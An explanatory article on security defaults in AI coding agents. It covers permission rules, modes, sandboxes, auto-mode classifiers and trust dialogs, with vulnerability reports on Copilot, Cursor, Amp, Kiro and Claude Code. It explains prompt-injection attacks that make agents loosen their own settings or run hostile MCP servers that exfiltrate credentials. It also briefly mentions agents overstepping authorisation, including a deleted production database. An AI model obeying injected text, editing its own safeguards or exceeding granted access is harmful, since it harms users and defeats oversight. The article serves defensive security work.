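# Default permissions, system prompts and sandbox settings as security risks in AI agents

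## What an agent's settings are and how they decide an action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account and acting on the results. Given a failing test, a coding agent can open the relevant files, edit them, run the test again and commit the result. Its settings determine what it may do without asking for approval, and every setting has a default value that applies when nobody has chosen one. Someone who installs an agent and uses it without changing the settings accepts the vendor's choices about which commands run without approval, which files the agent can read and which hosts it can contact. Those choices affect security because an agent often runs with its user's access, and some of the text it reads comes from strangers.

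The model only produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model that builds the prompt, runs the tool calls and applies permissions. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the vendor or deployer. A project can add its own instruction file, called CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Some tools ship with the harness, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A command that runs without further limits can use any credentials that the user's account can read, such as SSH keys and cloud tokens.

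Settings restrict an agent's actions at different points. A permission rule allows a kind of tool call, denies it, or requires the harness to ask a person. The permission mode decides what happens to a call that no rule covers. A sandbox limits the files, processes and network connections that a running command can reach, and the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces those limits.

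### The path of one tool call

The order of these checks matters, since an early one can settle a call before a later one applies. In its guide for developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic documents six steps:

1. Hooks run first. These are scripts that the operator supplies, and any of them can refuse the call. If a hook approves it, the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. The harness checks the deny rules. A match refuses the call, even in bypass mode, the permission mode in which tool calls run without approval prompts.
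3. The harness checks the ask rules. A match sends the call to a person, again even in bypass mode.
4. The permission mode applies. Bypass mode approves nearly everything that has got this far; the main exceptions are commands that would delete something like the home directory. A mode called acceptEdits approves file edits and a few commands such as `mkdir` and `mv` inside the working directory. Manual mode passes the call on.
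5. The harness checks the allow rules, and a match approves the call. File reads inside the working directory and a built-in set of read-only shell commands get through at this point with no rule at all.
6. Whatever remains goes to the user as an approval prompt or, in an application that embeds Claude Code, to a function that the application's developer wrote.

A command starts only after it is approved, and the sandbox, if it is on, takes effect at that point. With the sandbox on, Claude Code by default stops prompting for approval of most commands that run inside it.

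The permission page for ordinary users gives a shorter order: deny, ask, allow. This is correct for the rules alone, but it omits the mode, which the harness checks between ask and allow. This omission can seriously mislead an operator. For example, a developer might list only the file-reading tool as allowed and then switch on bypass mode, expecting the list to confine the agent. But the mode approves shell commands and file edits at step 4, before the harness reaches the list, and only a deny rule would have blocked those tools.

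Auto mode is a Claude Code permission mode in which a classifier (a second model) reviews the tool calls that no rule settles, in place of the user. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode unless someone chooses otherwise. According to Anthropic, the harness first applies any matching rules, then approves read-only actions and edits in the working directory, and sends most of the remaining calls to the classifier. On entering auto mode, however, the harness suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that approves every shell command.

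All of this may differ in another product or another year. An older copy of Anthropic's developer documentation put allow rules ahead of ask rules, and Docker's *Permissions* gives the order for Docker's own agent as deny, allow, ask. Under either order, a call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs without a prompt, whereas under Claude Code's current order somebody has to approve it.

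Claude Code accepts extensions called mods, which can answer the permission check themselves. Anthropic states that a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no administrator-set policy and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login.

### Three rules and two commands

Take a project with these rules, in which `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands and the asterisk stands for any text:

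```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(npm run deploy *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)"]
  }
}
```

The user asks the agent to build the project and publish it, and the model requests two commands. The first, `git push origin main`, matches the deny rule, so the harness blocks it without showing an approval prompt.

The second is `npm run build`, which runs whatever script the project has filed under the name "build". It matches neither the deny rule nor the ask rule. In Manual mode it passes on to the allow rules, matches one, and runs unasked. (Had the model requested `npm run deploy`, the ask rule and the allow rule would both have matched, and the ask rule would have won.) But the harness has compared only the text of the command with its patterns. It has not checked what the script does. Suppose the script writes a file into the user's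 home directory, outside the project. Whether that write succeeds depends on the sandbox and the mode:

| Session | `git push origin main` | `npm run build`, whose script writes to the home directory |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, sandbox off | Deny rule refuses it | Allow rule approves it and the write succeeds |
| Manual mode, sandbox on | Deny rule refuses it | The command runs and the operating system refuses the write, but a retry outside the sandbox is possible |
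| Manual mode, sandbox on, retries off | Deny rule refuses it | The command runs and the operating system refuses the write |
| Auto mode, sandbox off | Deny rule refuses it | The harness suspends the allow rule and the classifier decides |
| Bypass mode, sandbox off | Deny rule refuses it | The mode approves it and the write succeeds |

With the settings in the second row, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request it again with the sandbox off. Anthropic notes that an allow rule matching the command also approves the retry, so a rule written to avoid prompts for builds also lets a failed build run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables these retries. The first row applies to a user in Manual mode who hasn't changed the sandbox settings, since the sandbox is off by default.

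### How tiers of settings combine

An agent session usually takes its rules from more than one source. Anthropic ranks five sources for Claude Code. Managed settings, which an administrator controls, rank highest. Users and projects cannot override them, though for a few security settings a stricter value from a lower source still applies. Next come command-line settings, which last for one session, then a project file that stays on one person's machine, then a project file that the team shares through version control, and finally the user's own file for all projects. The effective configuration is what applies after the harness combines these sources.

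When a setting takes a single value, the agent uses the one from the highest-priority source. Permission rules are lists, and the agent combines the lists from all files. A deny rule in any file overrides conflicting allow rules in the others.

Suppose a company's managed settings deny `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses. A repository's shared settings file sets the mode to acceptEdits and allows npm scripts. The developer's own file sets Manual mode and denies reads of `.env`, a file that often holds a project's passwords. When the developer opens a terminal session in that repository and accepts it as trusted, the agent can edit files and run npm scripts without asking. The harness refuses commands that begin with `curl` and keeps the built-in file tools away from `.env`. Nobody chose this combination, and the developer's Manual mode has no effect because project settings override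 user settings.

Claude Code limits the permissions a repository can grant itself. Allow rules in a shared project file take effect only after the user trusts the folder, and the trust dialog lists them. Deny and ask rules apply at once, since they can only restrict. A project file also cannot start a session in auto mode or bypass mode. An administrator can go further and make managed settings the only source of permission rules.

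Settings also accumulate through use. When a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness usually writes an allow rule into the local project file, and the rule covers later sessions anywhere in that repository.

### What code enforces and what the model is asked to respect

A prohibition such as "Never push to the main branch" can go into CLAUDE.md, the system prompt or a deny rule. The result looks the same as long as the model complies, so it is easy to choose the wrong place. Only the deny rule still works if the model tries to push anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Text in a prompt or an instruction file affects what the model tries, not what the harness permits.

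When a user types a limit such as "don't push" into the conversation, the classifier in auto mode treats it as a reason to block a push, and the harness enforces the block. But Anthropic does not store the limit as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the transcript at each check, so the limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

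Limits enforced in code also have gaps. A rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, so a command that runs the same program but is written differently can get past it. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a file blocks the built-in file tools and the common shell commands that name the file, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. The sandbox does restrict the script, because the operating system applies the limit to every process that the command starts. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic lists the built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks among the things that run outside it, and the MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access.

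A sandbox needs to limit access to both the network and files. Anthropic argues that without network limits, a compromised agent could send SSH keys elsewhere, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* compares what replaces the approval prompt in three settings. The sandbox boundary replaces it when sandboxing is on, the classifier's judgement replaces it in auto mode, and nothing replaces it in bypass mode.

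### Why defaults weigh more when strangers supply the text

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a bug report that contains a sentence telling the agent to send a file somewhere. The model then requests that action as though the user had wanted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists this as one of four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The other three are that the model is overeager and goes beyond what the user authorised, makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, or pursues a goal of its own. The remedy in each case is to block the action, so the harness does not need to identify the cause, which it often cannot do.

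Two old principles of computer security apply to an agent's settings. Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its task requires. A fail-safe default means that the system denies access when nobody has decided whether to allow it, or when a check breaks down.

Claude Code follows the second principle in some places but not in others. If the server that reviews actions in auto mode returns no verdict, the harness blocks the action. In current versions, a scripted run with no mode set starts in Manual mode, and the harness blocks any call that needs approval unless a rule, hook or other mechanism grants it. But if a package the sandbox requires is missing, or the platform does not support the sandbox, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. An operator who depends on the sandbox has to set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which makes the program exit instead.

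The sandbox's defaults only partly follow the principle of least privilege. Commands inside it can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, and the list of permitted hosts starts empty. But these commands can read almost the whole disk, including credential files.

In ordinary software, a permissive default is often harmless until an attacker finds a way to run code. A text editor with access to the whole disk does nothing with that access when someone opens a malicious letter. An agent might, because the model processes the letter in the same stream of text as its instructions and can request any tool the harness offers. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent therefore has some chance of directing whatever access the settings allow, and the defaults determine that access for every user who has not changed them. The model may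 well ignore the injected text, or a classifier may catch the resulting action, but both can misjudge. A deny rule that matches, or a sandbox boundary that holds, blocks the action whether or not the model follows the injected text.

In practice, a default that is too strict can leave an agent with fewer limits than a looser one would. Anthropic reports that people who face constant prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that some switch to bypass mode to avoid them.

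## Which defaults products ship with and which defaults guidance and law ask for

Vendors trade off prompts against limits differently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 production agent systems, using documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports up to April 2026. The systems range from coding agents such as Claude Code to cloud platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, on which companies build their own agents.

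In the 21 systems surveyed, people commonly take part in an agent's security decisions through three controls. Sixteen systems offer scope configuration, which lets a person set which files, tools or networks the agent can reach. Fifteen have runtime approval, where the harness pauses for a person's approval before an action. Fourteen have policy specification, where somebody writes rules to constrain the agent.

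These numbers count controls that exist, even if they are off by default. Claude Code is among the sixteen partly because of its sandbox, which new users have to turn on. The fourteen are also a mixed group, because five of the policy layers that Wang and colleagues found in production depend on the model complying with text such as a CLAUDE.md file. A prompt injection that contradicts the text can defeat those layers.

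The survey comes closer to the question of defaults when it sorts systems by what they do before any user configuration:

- Open systems allow everything until the user restricts it. Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, is the plainest case.
- Partial systems allow common actions and hold back dangerous ones. Examples in April 2026 were Claude Code, which asked before acting, and Cursor, a code editor whose agent edited files freely but asked before running shell commands.
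- Closed systems deny actions until someone configures them. The survey puts OpenAI's coding agent Codex here, with Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.
- Tiered systems differ by layer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, denies tools at the level of the agent but allows those inside its sandbox.

The classes are imprecise. The open class also includes Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode, both of which skip approvals. The survey lists stricter starting settings for both products, so these modes are options rather than defaults. Codex is classed as closed, but it edits files and runs commands inside the project without asking, and restricts actions outside it.

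### Six products as installed

In the table below, the Claude Code row comes from Anthropic's documentation and the Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The other four rows come only from the survey, so later releases may differ. "Not given" means the default is not in the survey.

| Product and date | Approval | Files | Network | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 (sandbox: June 2026) | Auto mode in interactive terminal sessions | Edits in the working directory run unasked; the first read outside it brings up a question | No operating-system limit; the classifier reviews commands | Off |
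| Codex, June 2026 | The user approves actions that would cross the sandbox boundary | Edits in the workspace run unasked; edits elsewhere need approval | Off for commands; web search uses a stored index | On |
| Cursor, April 2026 | Shell commands prompt | Edits run unasked | Not given | Available; starting state not given |
| Gemini CLI, April 2026 | Every action prompts | Wider access needs approval | Not given | Available; starting state not given |
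| Copilot CLI, April 2026 | Each command prompts | The user must trust each directory | Not given | Not given |
| OpenClaw, April 2026 | Agent layer denies tools; tools inside the sandbox may run | Not given | Docker can limit it; starting state not given | Available through Docker; starting state not given |

The survey's description of Claude Code is out of date because Anthropic replaced the ask-first default with auto mode on most plans in August 2026. Wang and colleagues also wrote in the survey that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That broader claim is out of date too, because in auto mode a classifier now decides on many shell commands with no person involved.

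Claude Code and Codex have different default protections. Suppose a project's build script tries to send a private key to an outside server. Codex blocks network access for commands by default, so the transfer fails unless the user has approved network access. Claude Code relies by default on a classifier, which has to catch the problem before the build starts. Anthropic strips tool results from the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends, so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision, but this means the classifier may evaluate the build command without having seen the script. If the classifier approves the command, the operating system places no extra limit on the connection.

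The Codex default interrupts users more often because commands that need to download a package require approval, and software projects download packages often. Claude Code's classifier lets the agent install any dependency that the project already declares.

Auto mode therefore has a second layer of defaults that is easy to miss, the classifier's own rules. Anthropic's default rules block force pushes, production deployments and commands that download code and immediately run it. They allow the agent to push ordinary commits to any branch of the current repository, including the main one, unless the branch's name marks it as a deployment target or the content breaks another rule. They also allow the agent to read a `.env` file and send the credentials in it to the service they belong to. A team that wants a person to approve every push has to add an ask rule. The command `claude auto-mode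 defaults` prints the full list of default rules.

In auto mode, the harness prompts the user the first time the agent uses a file tool to read outside the working directories. The user's options include allowing all such reads from then on and blocking them in every later session and every mode. Scripted runs and background sessions allow the reads without prompting.

Defaults vary even within one product, so two colleagues who both use them can have agents with different permissions. Claude Code starts in Manual mode when an organisation has applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, or when the chosen model doesn't support auto mode. Codex checks whether the folder is under version control. OpenAI recommends the settings in the table for folders that are, and read-only access for those that aren't, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo a bad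 edit there. Codex may also stay read-only until the user trusts the directory.

### Agents on hosted platforms

A hosted agent runs on a vendor's or cloud provider's machines, so it usually can't access the user's own disk. What it can access depends on the identity it acts under. This is often a service identity, an account that belongs to the software and has its own permissions.

According to Wang and colleagues, an agent on Bedrock inherits its permissions from IAM, Amazon's system for granting access to people and programs, and Bedrock's guardrails apply only after someone attaches them. If a team runs a new agent under a role it created for something else, the agent gets whatever that role allows, even though nobody chose those permissions for the agent. Google's Agent Development Kit can restrict an agent's identity with OAuth scopes, which list what a program may do on an account's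 behalf.

Automated code review has the same weakness and is more exposed. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, describes review agents that have access to the organisation's secrets and run whenever someone, possibly a stranger, proposes a change to a repository. OWASP calls this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none. It recommends giving the review agent only the credentials the job needs and keeping deployment keys away from it.

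OpenAI's hosted version of Codex handles secrets more carefully by splitting each run into two phases. During setup, the container has network access to install dependencies, and any secrets the user has configured are available. The platform then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. If the agent follows an injected instruction in the second phase, it can't leak the configured secrets because they are gone, and by default it has no connection for sending data out.

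Some hosted agents give users no permissions to configure, so the vendor's default is the only policy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found no way to define permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

Each new connection between agents and services adds to what an agent can reach. OWASP advises against letting agents discover and connect to MCP servers without approval. It also warns against letting a sub-agent inherit all the permissions and credentials of the agent that started it.

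### Documentation and actual behaviour

The table is based entirely on documents, which can describe intended behaviour that differs from what the software does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey depends on public material and that products may contain undisclosed mechanisms.

Documentation also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's page from June 2026 describes `--full-auto`, an old Codex option for running with few interruptions, as deprecated but working. By the end of August, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that the option had been removed. Vaughan also reports that version 0.150.0 made the sandbox fail closed on Linux and Windows, so that it blocks denied paths it had previously allowed. If he is right, some earlier versions let commands reach denied paths even though the sandbox was on, as the documentation said, and a table of defaults would not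 have shown this.

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, first trying out the permission settings and then checking how the agents behaved on tasks. Codex asked the user for permission by default, which matches OpenAI's documentation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to grant it in advance. Their Claude tests covered the chatbot and the desktop agent Cowork, so the results aren't direct evidence about Claude Code.

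A walkthrough of this kind can reveal a missing prompt or a setting that has no effect. It is weaker evidence that a boundary holds, because the researchers could not inspect the code of any of the five products and tried only a limited set of tasks. Codex users can test a little further with OpenAI's `codex sandbox` command, which runs any command they choose under the sandbox. For example, they can try to write to a forbidden path and see whether the sandbox blocks it.

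### OWASP's advice and the Cyber Resilience Act

OWASP recommends running coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or a temporary cloud workspace. It advises developers to restrict which commands the agent can execute, keep it away from SSH keys and other stored credentials, and block outbound network access when a task doesn't need it. It also recommends using short-lived credentials limited to the task.

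By default, Codex uses a sandbox and blocks network access for commands, while Claude Code does neither. Even with Claude Code's sandbox turned on, sandboxed commands can read directories such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws` unless an operator lists them under `denyRead`. For operators who want to confine more than shell commands, Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or a separate sandbox program.

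OWASP addresses most of its advice to developers who run agents. It tells them to build a sandbox but doesn't ask vendors to ship one. It also warns about auto-accept modes because they remove confirmation prompts and leave execution unrestricted. Auto mode only partly fits this description, since it replaces most of the prompts with a classifier. Vendors could meet the guidance's aims with quite different defaults.

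The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", a category that includes commercial software. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply these products with a secure default configuration and to let users reset them to their original state, unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must also be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these updates must install automatically by default, with a simple way to opt out and the option to postpone them.

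As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026. The duties on default configuration and updates apply from 11 December 2027. They apply to products that reached the market before then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. An agent that changes every few weeks may well meet that condition, though not every update is a substantial modification.

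An agent installed on a user's own computer appears to fit the Act's definition of a product. Hosted services are harder to classify. The Act covers remote data processing when the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The servers that run the model for an installed agent seem to meet that test. A service that customers use only through a website generally falls outside the Act, and the EU regulates many cloud services under a separate law, the NIS2 Directive.

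The Act does not specify what a secure default is for an agent. Manufacturers apply the requirement based on their own risk assessments, so one vendor might defend a sandbox that is on by default, while another might argue that a well-tested classifier is enough. Annex I also requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from changes in function where technically feasible. This could matter a good deal for agents, because a single release can include both a security fix and a more permissive default, and a user who postpones the release to avoid the new default also misses the fix.

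### How strict a default should be

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it described Claude Code's ask-first default as "purposefully conservative". *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented the new mode as a safer choice for long-running work than switching off the checks altogether. By August the company wanted auto mode to be the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off, in bypass mode. On these figures, a strict default protects fewer people than it seems to, since many turn it off and others may be approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate is only limited evidence of habit, though, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

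Usefulness is another argument for auto mode. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, Anthropic found that users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These customers chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of customers they were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

OpenAI identified much the same problem and kept a different default. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and a full-access mode without oversight. With auto-review, a second agent reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary instead of the user. In the June 2026 documentation, however, the user is still the default reviewer and auto-review is optional.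 The sandbox stays on under either setting.

One argument for closed defaults is that they protect people who never open the settings. If nobody has considered whether an agent needs the network, a closed default leaves it off. Wang and colleagues also attribute every public incident in their collection to open defaults, including one in which Replit's agent deleted a production database. Their survey doesn't count the sessions that ran with open defaults and caused no harm, so it is a weak basis for estimating a failure rate.

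The same survey also describes how closed defaults loosen with use. A strict agent interrupts its user, who clicks "always allow" to get on with the work, and each click widens what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found support for narrowing access again in only two products, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator policy), although Claude Code users can edit their settings files by hand. No product showed users how much access they had granted over a session. Wang and colleagues inferred this loosening from how the products work and did not study users, but Anthropic's figure for bypass mode suggests that many people do loosen a strict default.

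Drift is mainly a problem for defaults that rely on permission prompts. A strict sandbox can reduce these interruptions. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Turning the sandbox on by default would therefore restrict the agent more while interrupting the user much less.

Turning on Anthropic's sandbox by default would break some installations. Anthropic does not support the sandbox on native Windows, and Linux users must install two extra packages. Recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to the system's security policy, and some development tools don't work inside the sandbox. These problems may help explain why Anthropic leaves it off. OpenAI faces similar problems but ships Codex with its sandbox on, including a version for native Windows.

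An administrator can also start from a closed default and loosen it deliberately. *Running Codex safely* explains that OpenAI internally permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, which rules out full access. OpenAI's network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

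## Vulnerability reports on permissive defaults

In a vulnerability report, a researcher shows what a default allowed in a particular version of a product, which may differ from the documented behaviour. The researcher usually publishes an account of the flaw, and the vendor or a partner organisation files a short record in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, a list of affected versions and often a severity score.

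A working demonstration shows that an attack was possible, but not how often attackers used it, since researchers test on their own machines and accounts. The number of reports on a product does not measure its risk either, because researchers choose which products to examine and some flaws never get a CVE number.

Some demonstrations also depend on a setting that the user has already loosened. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on agents, ten of them from Embrace The Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger. In the eleventh, a malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira led Cursor to leak secrets, but only if the developer had turned off approvals for the Jira MCP server or switched on Auto-Run. This attack is therefore evidence about optional settings, whereas Rehberger's attacks on GitHub Copilot and Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp worked with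 the products as installed.

### Agents that can edit their own settings

Many coding agents keep their permission rules in an ordinary text file. If the harness lets the agent edit that file without approval, a prompt injection can get the agent to loosen the rules and then act under the looser ones. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists altered agent configuration as technique AML.T0081. A common name helps because CVE records classify such flaws differently, with Copilot's under command injection and Cursor's under improper authorization.

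In mid-2025, Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor created and changed files in the project folder by default without asking, and saved the changes to disk before the user could review them. A settings file in the same folder could also turn off every confirmation prompt through an experimental setting. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger showed that injected text could make Copilot turn this setting on, after which it ran shell commands without asking on Windows, macOS and Linux.

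Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix on 12 August. Rehberger credits one other researcher with also reporting it and thinks a third found it in parallel, which suggests it wasn't hard to find.

The official record does not show everyone who was exposed. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists one affected product, Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the vulnerability in VS Code, a different editor. An administrator who checked installed software against that list would have had no reason to update VS Code.

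According to NIST's *CVE-2025-54130 Detail* (2025), Cursor versions before 1.3.9 let the agent write most files in the workspace without approval. Editing an existing dotfile, a file whose name begins with a dot and which often holds settings, required approval, but creating a new one did not. If a project had no editor settings file, injected text could therefore make the agent create one and then run code. GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) describes a similar flaw involving the file that lists MCP servers. Version 1.3.9 fixed both flaws, and the records appeared on 4 and 5 August 2025.

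By default, Amp could write files outside the project without approval, which most agents cannot do. This exposed Amp's settings even though they were outside the project, in the user's VS Code settings file. The file listed the shell commands that Amp ran without asking and its MCP servers, and Amp started any new server as soon as one was added to the list. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* shows that injected text could make Amp change either list and so run code on the developer's machine. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of his report. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates the public account to 5 August.

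Amazon's coding agent Kiro has had the problem twice. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had fixed the first case by 5 August 2025, in version 0.1.42. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, it received no CVE number. Rehberger had recommended, among other things, moving sensitive options such as the list of approved commands out of the project and into the user's profile. The Amp case shows that this works only if the agent can't write to the profile. A year later the security company Intezer (2026) reported that an attacker could run code through a changed MCP configuration file in the user's home directory, because Kiro reloads the file whenever it changes and starts the servers it lists. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *August 2026* (2026), lists this second case as CVE-2026-10591, disclosed on 22 July 2026.

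*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the Amp case as a failure of tamper resistance, the principle that a restricted component must not be able to alter the parts that restrict it. The paper proposes preventing the agent from writing to security-critical settings files and requiring a person's approval for any change to them. Tamper resistance is an old principle and fairly easy to apply when a developer uses one agent.

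Settings are harder to protect when a project has two agents. Willison (2025) points out that an agent locked out of its own settings may still be able to write to another agent's, and that the second agent could then loosen the first one's rules. Rehberger had raised the same possibility in his Copilot report, since developers often run several agents in one project and the settings files are stored together. This remains possible if a vendor protects only its own files, or if a sandbox permits writes anywhere in the project folder.

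### Settings that arrive with a project

A stranger can also write an agent's settings before the agent starts, because a cloned repository may contain permission rules, hooks and a list of MCP servers. Teams have good reason to share these settings, but the harness needs to ignore them until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code asks for this trust in a dialog that appears when a user opens a folder they have not yet trusted.

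Claude Code versions earlier than 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the startup trust dialog, which exposed anyone who started it in an untrusted directory. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-59536, dates from 3 October 2025. Users who had left automatic updates on received the fix that way.

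Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* discusses flaws of this kind. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of the post, one involved a hook in a repository's settings file that could run at startup. Anthropic's remedy was to neither read nor execute project configuration until the user has decided whether to trust the project. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that Amazon's Q extension for VS Code loaded a project's MCP servers without a prompt or trust check.

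Later reports on Claude Code concerned specific settings that a project file should not have been able to control. In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, in which Utevsky recounts these reports and adds a new case. The table follows that account.

| Case | What a project's files could do | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536, October 2025 | Start MCP servers before the user accepted the trust dialog | 1.0.111 delays the servers until after the dialog |
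| CVE-2026-21852, January 2026 | Redirect Claude Code's API traffic to an attacker's server | 2.0.65 ignores the setting in project files |
| CVE-2026-33068, March 2026 | Set bypass mode and thereby skip the trust dialog | 2.1.53 ignores the setting in project files |
| TrustFall, April 2026 | Approve the project's own MCP servers, which start once the user accepts the dialog | None; Anthropic declined the report |

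The setting behind CVE-2026-21852, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, determines the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. These requests normally carry the conversation and a credential. Some companies legitimately change the address to route traffic through their own server, but there is much less reason for a repository to set it for everyone who clones the code.

Utevsky argues that Anthropic has fixed individual settings as people reported them, without reviewing the practice of accepting powerful settings from project files. If so, this is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because a new setting works from a project file until somebody notices that it shouldn't. He proposes that only the user's own settings, managed settings or command-line options should be able to approve MCP servers or tool calls. This would be less convenient for teams, because each member would have to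 opt in once to servers that the repository can now enable for everyone.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked the Claude Code flaw CVE-2025-59536 "Exploitation: none", as it did the Copilot and Cursor flaws. This is weak reassurance, because CISA assessed the Claude Code flaw about seven hours after its record appeared and the Copilot flaw after 22 hours. The Copilot record has changed since, most recently in February 2026, but the assessment still has its August 2025 timestamp. Successful attacks may also leave little evidence in the agent's own logs. In the TrustFall case, the hostile program starts before the user sees Claude Code's first prompt, so Utevsky advises anyone who has run an affected version on an untrusted repository to replace the credentials the program could have accessed.

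### Four trust dialogs compared

TrustFall concerns what happens after the user accepts the trust dialog. Utevsky examined Claude Code 2.1.129 closely and checked three other command-line agents for the same behaviour. All four preselected acceptance, so the user could trust a folder by pressing Enter once, and then started MCP servers defined by the project.

| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists them by name | Preselected answer |
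|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust this folder |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

This attack requires neither prompt injection nor any action by the model. The harness starts each server outside any sandbox before the model requests a tool call, so neither a more robust model nor a classifier that reviews the model's actions would help.

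In Claude Code, a project could approve its own MCP servers through the `enableAllProjectMcpServers` setting, or through a second setting that approved servers by name. A project's allow rules could also approve calls to a server's tools in advance, although the model still had to request the call.

According to Anthropic, the servers in a project's `.mcp.json` file have their own approval prompt. This does not necessarily contradict Utevsky, since in the version he tested, the project's settings could approve the servers before the user saw the prompt. Two months before his report, Anthropic had treated a similar result as a bug. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), a third-party copy of the release notes, lists a 5 March security fix for a problem that silently enabled every server in `.mcp.json` on first run. Anthropic may have treated Utevsky's case differently because a settings file had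 approved the servers, even if the same stranger supplied both.

A user's decision to trust a repository can also remain in effect after its files change. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all of which read configuration from the project folder. A user might inspect a repository, find nothing wrong and trust it. If a later update adds a server, the earlier decision may still apply.

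### Default workflows for automated builds

Software teams also run agents in automated builds, which start on a server when somebody proposes a change. Vendors supply ready-made workflow components for this, and many teams presumably use them mostly unmodified. Anthropic's official component for GitHub is `claude-code-action`.

The trust dialog never appears in a build because there is no terminal to show it in. Utevsky reports that Anthropic's component also enables the project's MCP servers automatically. The attack therefore doesn't need a settings file that approves the server or a user who presses Enter, as it does on a developer's machine. If the workflow runs on a proposed change that contains a hostile `.mcp.json`, the server starts and can read any credentials the job has.

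Adversa tested this on its own repository, with a fake secret planted in the job's environment. Within seconds of the workflow starting, an outside server the researchers controlled received all the job's environment variables, including the fake secret. The test confirms what the component does with a hostile file, but not how many public projects a stranger could attack. That depends on whether each project runs the workflow on outsiders' changes and which secrets it makes available to the job.

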